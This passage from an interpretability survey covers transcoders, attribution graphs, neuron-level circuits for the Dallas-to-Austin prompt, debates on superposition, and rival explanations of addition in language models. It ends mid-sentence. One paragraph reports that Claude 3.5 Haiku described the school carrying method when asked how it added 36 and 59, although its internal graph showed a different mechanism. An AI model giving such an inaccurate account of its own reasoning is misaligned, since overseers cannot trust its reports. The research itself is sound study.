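The circuits for identifying indirect objects and copying consist mainly of attention heads. Researchers studying factual recall have looked more closely at the MLP blocks, so they have to choose which units to divide these blocks into. They can use the model's own neurons, or they can train a second network to find features, on the assumption that the neurons are too polysemantic to interpret.

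Two teams have studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one using learned features and the other using neurons, so the two approaches can be compared. The correct next word is "Austin". A model could first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Both teams looked for the Texas step. Each analysed the prompt in a single fully trained model, so their results are not evidence that the ability is emergent in either sense.

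### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x and rewrites it using many more features than x has entries:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The first line, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature. Because of the ReLU, most features can be completely inactive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

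loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activation, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate. A higher λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, but label them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them most.

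An SAE trained after an MLP block might show that Texas is represented there, but the computation that produced it still runs through thousands of neurons. A transcoder replaces that computation. It reads the block's input and learns to predict the block's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found that the transcoders performed at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and human interpretability.

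A model may strengthen the same piece of information in several layers, and separate transcoders then find a near-copy of the same feature in each. To avoid this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder at the AI company Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l and yˡ is the real output of that layer's MLP block, then

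aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec(k→l) aᵏ, with the sum over all layers k up to l.

JumpReLU gives zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The loss adds up the squared errors ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² over the layers, plus a penalty for each feature of

λ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ),

where dᵢ joins into one long vector everything that feature i writes to any layer. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is roughly a count of the strongly active features.

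The team trained its largest cross-layer transcoder, which had 30 million features, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model that can run on its own. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude trivial predictions, the set included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up in a replacement model, because each layer receives the slightly wrong results of the layers before it.

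To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version at each layer and token position, and add this difference back as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values in the original run. The error terms ensure that the local model produces exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match does not show that the two compute the answer in the same way.

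With everything else frozen, the effect of one active feature on the input of another is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the strength of the source and w(s→t) adds up the paths from what the source writes to what the target reads. A target's total input, before its threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 1.2 from a Texas feature, 0.9 from a feature for naming capitals, 0.3 from a Dallas feature and 0.6 from an error term. (These numbers are invented.) Its total input is 3.0, and 20% of that has no explanation, because error terms have no incoming edges and nobody can interpret them.

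An attribution graph consists of these edges, the prompt's tokens and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has 90% fewer nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then manually group the remaining features by related meaning.

### Texas as a middle step in Claude 3.5 Haiku

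Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the Dallas prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin".

The team then tested the graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the group of features for naming capitals almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the group for naming capitals but left the Texas features largely unaffected. When the team inhibited the group for naming capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

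In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and recorded which California features became active. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, inhibiting the Texas features might have damaged the answer, but the swap would not have produced California's capital. Swaps also worked for places that were not US states, although some of these needed stronger activation.

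The graph also contains direct positive connections from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. The swap shows that the Texas features can determine the answer under a strong enough intervention, but it doesn't measure how much each route contributes without one.

The prompt is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Researchers from five organisations have published replications and extensions of the graphs on Neuronpedia. The method is therefore no longer confined to one company, but wider use does not change how to interpret a single edge.

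### What the graph can miss

The Dallas–Austin shortcut might exist in the model or only in the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar problem with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for Denmark. Separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder reduced the path to features in the first layer. This made the graph much easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model contains that loop, the simpler graph is unfaithful.

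The training penalty encourages such simplifications. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. Its combined vector has length √2, so at low activation its penalty is proportional to about 1.41, compared with 2 for two separate features that write the same vectors. At high activation, where tanh has levelled off, the single feature's penalty is half that of the two features. A transcoder can reduce its loss by replacing a chain of features with one feature that writes directly to later layers. Some of the Dallas–Austin connection might have arisen in this way, whereas the swap to Sacramento is evidence about the original model.

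More generally, Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of the same disturbances in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In their case studies, they also tried interventions at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. The results are therefore better evidence for the general order of the steps than for the strength of any particular edge.

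Frozen attention is a more basic limitation. For a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that an earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token. The account of induction heads does explain this. Similarly, on the Dallas prompt, the graph can show what information arrives at the last position but not how the attention heads selected it. A unified account of recall would need to combine such graphs with explanations of attention.

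### The same step in neurons

Ameisen and colleagues also tried neurons as a baseline, ignoring any with an activation below a threshold. Both types of transcoder did substantially better. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons have not had a fair comparison. They point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not report the obvious test, which is to keep the tracing method and replace the transcoder features with neurons.

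They made two changes to the usual way of finding neuron circuits. The first was to use the activations inside the MLP block. Earlier studies had often used the block's output, in which a matrix has already mixed the neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so there is a reason for useful properties to align with single neurons during training, but not with the entries of the mixed output. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.

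Their second change was to select neurons using RelP instead of integrated gradients. RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor it applied in the current run. A neuron's score is its activation, or the difference between its activations on two prompts, multiplied by the gradient in this simplified model. RelP needs only one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients used ten.

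RelP has to adjust the gradient because the MLP blocks in Llama multiply two quantities together. Suppose these are 2x and 3x, so their product is 6x². At x = 1 the product is 6 but its gradient is 12, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives x a score of 12, twice the actual output. RelP halves the gradient at such steps, and the scores then add up to the right total.

The team compared neurons with SAE features on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They kept the highest-scoring units and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. Circuits of SAE features needed to be about as large. The task is a simple grammatical one, and the 200 neurons are not a complete circuit because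 the attention heads were left intact.

For the Dallas question, they used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers, except for 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons. They then picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels, which another language model had written, and sorted them into six groups.

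| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "State" in English or in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 could change the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states, so the middle step appears in neurons too.

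A single neuron from the "say a capital" group also had a consistent effect across 50 similar questions. In most of them, varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state. This suggests that Llama also maps the state to its capital in a separate step.

The agreement between the two studies is encouraging because they used different models and units, but the matching groups make it look closer than it is. Arora and colleagues knew Anthropic's categories when they chose 23 of 257 neurons, and they set the strength of each intervention to suit the group. Suppressing Texas is also a weaker test than inserting California, because the expected result is only that the answer changes to some other capital. Neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, so the model must distinguish Dallas from Houston by a combination of the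 two or by something outside the group.

Neurons make it easier to study how a capability emerges during training, because every checkpoint has the same neurons and researchers don't have to match SAE features between checkpoints. Researchers could follow the two Texas neurons back through training to see whether the state step formed before the model began to name the right capital. This advantage doesn't extend to comparisons across model sizes, because separate models have no shared neurons. Even within one training run, a neuron's function can change.

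### Splitting, absorption and unstable features

Several known faults make it doubtful that learned features match the variables the model uses, which would justify the extra training and the error terms. One is feature splitting, where a dictionary (the set of features that an SAE or transcoder has learned) divides a concept into many narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features, so a larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error but makes splitting worse.

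One of the Texas features active on the Dallas prompt responds mainly to Texan law and government, which have little to do with its role in the answer. Researchers made the single "Texas" node in Anthropic's diagram by grouping features like this one by hand.

A related fault, absorption, follows from the SAE loss. Suppose the word "Dallas" should activate two features, "US city" and "Dallas", each with strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. The penalty is 2λ. The SAE could instead learn a single Dallas feature with strength √2, pointing halfway between the two directions. The reconstruction is identical, but the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second solution, and the city feature is inactive on Dallas. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. In a circuit diagram, such a gap could make the model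 appear to handle Dallas by a different mechanism from other cities.

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed can also produce different features, an instability that Barez and colleagues list among the failure modes of SAEs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for general readers, reports that teams who mapped the same model obtained different features. The XOR network presents a similar problem, since several algorithms fit the same evidence. A dictionary with a low loss describes the activations compactly, but another dictionary might do so equally well.

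Practical results have also been disappointing. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on interpretability research, cites the finding that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models. Astral Codex Ten reports that learned features have generally failed to outperform simpler methods on tasks such as lie detection. These results matter a lot for controlling models but less for explaining them, because a simple classifier can detect a lie without showing how the model produced it.

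Improved dictionaries may correct some of these faults. A "Matryoshka" SAE arranges its features in nested sets, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. In the example, a small set might contain "US city" but no Dallas feature, so "US city" would have to be active on Dallas. Ameisen and colleagues think such variants may help because concepts exist at several levels of generality, which a flat list cannot represent. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether any list of features, however long, would be a complete description of a model, an objection that a better dictionary would not resolve.

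### Goodfire's case against superposition

Researchers turned to learned features because superposition seemed to make neurons unreadable. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed that premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He argues that the field misread its best-known examples, some of which he had helped to publish. He believes that neurons mostly combine related things, not the unrelated ones expected under superposition, and that what looks arbitrary usually results from gradual growth.

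His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization. Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think its triggers were unrelated. If he is right, following a neuron through training would help explain it, as well as show when it formed.

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks both contain a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes reduce its activation. The additional examples matter because people can find something in common between almost any two things after seeing them.

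Cammarata also reports that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, without changing its size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, without combining unrelated ones. This is more direct evidence against superposition than reinterpreting a single neuron, though it applies to only one family of image networks.

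For language models, he relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". The audit estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, with 2% to 4% not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

The two percentages come from different models, tools and standards, so they are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, a survey of the reactions. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a better comparison. The 1.7% was for GPT-2 XL, and when Cammarata examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from the same model with modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The model had not changed, so most of the increase must come from better tools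 or a looser definition. Cammarata says the figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and what is regarded as a single thing, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but miss what it means in combination with others. The Dallas circuit is a harmless example, since a neuron that responds mainly to Houston helps represent Dallas.

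Whether a model's neurons are readable does not establish whether it uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, another Alignment Forum post, describes three ways in which a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, a rotation, two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, so each neuron responds to both features even though the network has no more features than neurons. Conversely, all the MLP neurons could be readable while features still overlapped in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons.

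#### The November neuron study

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's position more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP sub-blocks. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of the computation, as measured by average loss, seems to depend on a small number of strong activations. But a small average increase could still hide serious damage to a rare ability, just as a smooth loss curve can hide a sudden breakthrough.

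To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components activate it and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered much more than the rest. This partly answers Nanda's first objection, because a neuron's job is no longer defined only by whether the texts that activate it look alike to a reader. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

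They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and then tested the descriptions in three ways.

- From the description alone, a judge model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be undone. This applied where the neuron was strongly active.
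- Texts written from the description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is impressive because a vague description would be unlikely to pass it. The first is easier than it sounds, since almost any description of a Colorado neuron would separate texts about Colorado from random ones. Separating them from texts about neighbouring states would be a harder test. The tests also examine neurons individually, so they don't address Nanda's point about combinations.

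Neither Goodfire's neuron study nor Arora's result on grammar settles whether neurons or cross-layer features better explain the Dallas prompt. Settling it would require tracing the prompt with both in the same model, using the same number of units and the same intervention to replace Texas with California. If both traces predicted "Sacramento" equally well, the explanation could be that the model represents the state and then looks up its capital, and the choice of unit would be a matter of convenience. If one trace predicted it less well, its units would have missed part of the mechanism.

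### Alternatives to both units

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to divide up. Training a weight-sparse transformer forces most of its weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Arora and colleagues cite this work as evidence that building sparsity into the architecture helps interpretation, and they think ordinary models may be moving in the same direction. A circuit found in a sparse model explains that model directly, without a transcoder and its error terms. But it doesn't explain Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama, which might recall the capital of Texas by a different mechanism.

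Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and divides its weights into a sum of simpler parts, chosen so that any one input needs only a few. Its unit is a piece of the computation, while a neuron or feature is a value that the computation produces. For the Dallas prompt, a useful part would turn states into their capitals, whichever neurons it passes through. This approach is close to that of Kangaslahti and colleagues, who divided changes in loss among directions in weight space. Parameter decomposition suits questions about training because training changes the weights.

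Other methods decode the whole residual stream, so researchers don't have to choose between neurons and features. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to see which words the model would predict if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues also discuss the newer Jacobian lens, which decodes intermediate representations in another way. On the Dallas prompt, a lens could reveal the unstated step if "Texas" scored highly in the model's middle layers. This would show only that the information was present. Researchers would still need an intervention, such as the swap to California, to find out whether the model used it.

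## Addition in language models: several explanations of one ability

Addition is one of the few abilities that researchers have both measured across model sizes and taken apart inside language models. Wei and colleagues listed three-digit addition and subtraction as emergent at 13 billion parameters, but at that size the ability had barely appeared. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit sums about half the time and longer ones less than 10% of the time. The next size up, with 175 billion parameters, did far better. *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists its accuracy on addition:

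| Digits in each number | No examples in the prompt | A few examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 9.3% |

These scores give no credit for a nearly correct answer, so the objection about metrics applies to them. But that objection does not explain why accuracy falls so steeply as the sums get longer. If the model got each digit right equally often in longer sums, 80% accuracy on three-digit sums would imply about 70% on five-digit sums.

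*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that the loss on correct arithmetic answers improves smoothly with model size. Addition was therefore emergent across scale when measured by accuracy, but not by loss. The model size needed for addition has also fallen since 2022. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025), Qwen3-8B, with only 8 billion parameters, adds almost perfectly without any examples.

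Researchers who studied the internals of language models mostly chose models that already added well and numbers that fit into a single token. They arrived at three explanations, which lead to different predictions about how a model gets from 36 + 59 to 95.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) analysed GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The study used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and located the important components by activation patching. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations.

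About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP blocks were enough for high faithfulness. Many respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one activates on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. The team assigned a rule to a neuron if the overlap between the prompts that activate it most and the prompts the rule covers exceeded 60%. This method classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

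On this account, no single procedure adds the numbers. Each neuron favours some answers, and the right answer collects the most support. Three invented neurons show how this could work for 36 + 59:

| Candidate | Favours 80 to 99 | Favours 90 to 109 | Favours numbers ending in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 94 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 105 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

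To test the account, the team removed all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on prompts covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. Prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong matched the rules of more neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

The team acknowledges that people chose the categories, and a neuron that overlaps 60% with a rule may do something else the rest of the time. The classification also does not show where a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 gets its input, which must already reflect the sum.

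### Probing and its limits

To find that missing step, researchers need to know how the model represents numbers before it has the answer. One way to find out is to train small classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the answer with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues trained one to choose the right answer from 1,000 possibilities. It was accurate only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards, which agrees with their circuit.

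A probe can fail because it assumes the wrong geometry for the representation. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe for the first digit of a model's answer to three-digit sums failed at every layer, but a circular probe, which assumes the digits lie around a circle, succeeded. Yet *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that linear probes can recover a number's value. Both results may be right, because a representation can have a linear part and a circular part.

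A probe can also succeed by doing the work itself. If the activations identify the number 36, a flexible classifier can learn from labelled examples that 36 is a perfect square, even if the model never represents squares. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, check for this. For numbers, the procedure would be:

1. Give every number from 0 to 99 a random label from 0 to 9.
2. Train the same kind of probe to predict these labels.
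3. Test it on new prompts that contain the same numbers.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the real probe. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

If the real probe scores 95% and the control scores 90%, the probe can memorise almost anything about a number, so its success is little evidence about the model. If the control instead scores 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, the information was probably in the activations in a form that is easy to read.

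Even then, as with the logit lens, only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information. It could be a by-product of another computation and go unused by later components. Barez and colleagues note that early probing research found many kinds of information in activations, and they urge caution about what its presence implies.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a geometric shape to the models' activations and then used it to intervene on them. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

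A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 359 had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the activations also changed roughly in a straight line as the number grew. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these patterns with a period of 100:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

The matrix C, found by linear regression, turns the nine numbers in the brackets into an activation vector. With only one period, the formula traces an ordinary helix, which circles while moving steadily forwards.

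To check whether GPT-J uses this shape, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number and inserted the fitted vector for the correct first number. The table gives the largest increase in the correct answer's logit at any layer.

| Inserted vector | Increase in logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
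| Polynomial | 3.09 |

Principal components are a strong baseline because they are the directions in which the activations vary most. The helix outperformed them, and the circles alone did nearly as well as the helix. When the team fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, inserting it had no such effect. This check works like a control task, because a shape flexible enough to fit anything would also have worked with the shuffled numbers. But the helix does not fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers, since principal components did better on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

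Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, using the clock algorithm from small networks. For 36 + 59, the angles on each circle add up as follows:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195 |

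Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The smaller circles help prevent this, and the linear part can separate 95 from 195. The linear part would be a poor method on its own. When the team added numbers along a line that fitted GPT-J's representations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), less than 20% of sums below 100 were correct.

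In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 move most of the information about the two numbers to the final position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build helix(a + b), and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into logits. The team could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that would perform the rotation, the step that would make this a clock. Finding helix(a + b) is weaker evidence of a clock, because a model that represents numbers as helices would probably represent its answer that way however it calculated the sum. The pizza algorithm also starts from numbers on circles.

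The evidence was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where helix(a + b) had less effect on the output. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLP blocks multiply two quantities together.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path in the graph estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding numbers near 36 and near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model does not need to carry a one if the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the answer.

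The lookup features fill the gap in the heuristics account. The input to a transcoder feature is a weighted sum, so if it reads the two numbers directly, their contributions simply add up. For any such feature,

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4).

If each number contributes separately to a feature's input, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active whenever its input is positive, and is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, makes that total positive. It must then also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't sum to 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs an intermediate step between itself and the two numbers.

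The team tested the paths by suppressing features in the original model. Suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which keeps the tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. Suppressing the rough-size features had little effect on the last-digit path.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also contributes to predictions in texts that don't mention addition. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This is better evidence for a reusable step than the single prompt, because the same feature affects the answer in a very different context.

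When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. The graph for that exchange contained the same rough-size and last-digit features as before, so the model's description was not a reliable guide to its mechanism.

### How far the explanations conflict

Both Nikankin's team and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models cannot fully explain why one team found heuristics and the other an algorithm. Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. If s is the sum, a neuron that is active only when cos(2π(s − 5)/10) is greater than 0.9 would respond only to sums ending in 5. With the same cut-off, a neuron that follows cos(2π(s − 95)/100) would respond to sums from 88 to 102, and again from 188 unless the linear part of the helix rules those out. These neurons would look like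 two heuristics to someone who plotted their activity and like two circles of the helix to someone who fitted waves to it.

Ameisen and colleagues make a similar connection, describing their features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock's separate calculations. But some of their important features, such as one for numbers that start with 9, do not correspond to any wave.

GPT-J's most common mistakes do not help to choose between the accounts, because each account could explain them. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that failures to carry could not explain the low answers. The clock explains such errors because numbers that differ by 10, such as 85 and 95, have the same position on the three smallest circles. In a bag of heuristics, the neurons that favour the right range may give the correct answer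 too little support. If GPT-J has separate paths like Haiku's, the rough estimate may be off by more than 5.

The accounts disagree about how models compute the last digit of a sum. In the clock account, one operation handles every pair of digits, whereas Haiku's graph has separate lookup features for different pairs, like entries in a memorised table. Both could be correct, since nobody has shown that GPT-J uses a lookup table or that Haiku uses rotation.

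The method of addition may also vary with the model and the length of the numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate pathways for different digit positions in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, even in models that read a number such as 147 as a single token. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examined how Gemma-2-2b's method changes with the number of digits, and concluded that the model had not learned general rules for addition. An explanation of two-digit addition may therefore not extend to four-digit addition, which even the largest GPT-3 model mostly got wrong.

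No published study seems to have tested all three accounts in one model. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) describes a wider problem, that much current interpretability work consists of case studies that are difficult to compare and generalise. GPT-J would suit a direct comparison because there is already evidence for two of the accounts in that model. Researchers could train transcoders on it, look for a lookup feature for 6 and 9, remove it, and rerun all 10,000 sums. If the model looks up pairs of digits, the new errors should fall mostly in the 200 sums that combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. If it uses rotation, there may be no such feature, and removing the neurons most active on this pair should cause errors on many other pairs too.

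A second experiment could insert the point on the helix for a number the model never sees as a single token, such as 36.5. If the model adds by rotation, the answer should move half a step around each circle. A lookup table would be more likely to produce the last digit for 36 or 37, or to lose the last digit altogether.

### Addition over training and scale

Of the three teams, only Nikankin and colleagues followed their mechanism through training. They examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. On average, 79% of the heuristics' contribution at a checkpoint came from neurons that still followed the same rule at the end of training. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every checkpoint, so the team found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics later replaced.

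They concluded that the mechanism emerges steadily rather than abruptly. But they started at step 23,000 because it was the earliest of these checkpoints with good arithmetic performance. The study therefore covers how the model refined an ability it already had, and does not explain how accuracy first rose.

The evidence across model sizes is even more limited. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in both sizes of Llama 3, but both models could already add. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, LLaMA-2 13B did no better than LLaMA-2 7B on probing measures, while Mistral-7B, from a different family, did better than both. None of these results explains why GPT-3 improved so much at addition between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

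The heuristics account suggests how a jump could happen. A model that outputs the number with the most support keeps answering 85 while support for 95 slowly grows, then switches when 95 overtakes it. Accuracy over all sums would jump if many of these switches happened at about the same time, and climb gradually if they were spread out.

The lookup and clock accounts differ on when the switches should happen. Sums with different last digits should become correct at different times if a model learns pairs of digits separately, but many of them should improve together if it learns to rotate a circle. Researchers could test this on Pythia's public checkpoints from before step 23,000 by measuring accuracy and the probability of the right answer for each of the 100 pairs of last digits. They could then repeat the comparison across Pythia's several model sizes.

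## The same tasks in other models and architectures

Each explanation of addition came from a few particular models, and what holds for GPT-J may not hold for Claude. The general idea that findings carry over is known as the universality hypothesis. Chris Olah and his co-authors proposed in 2020 that different neural networks learn similar features and circuits when they face similar tasks. The hypothesis combines three claims that need separate evidence:

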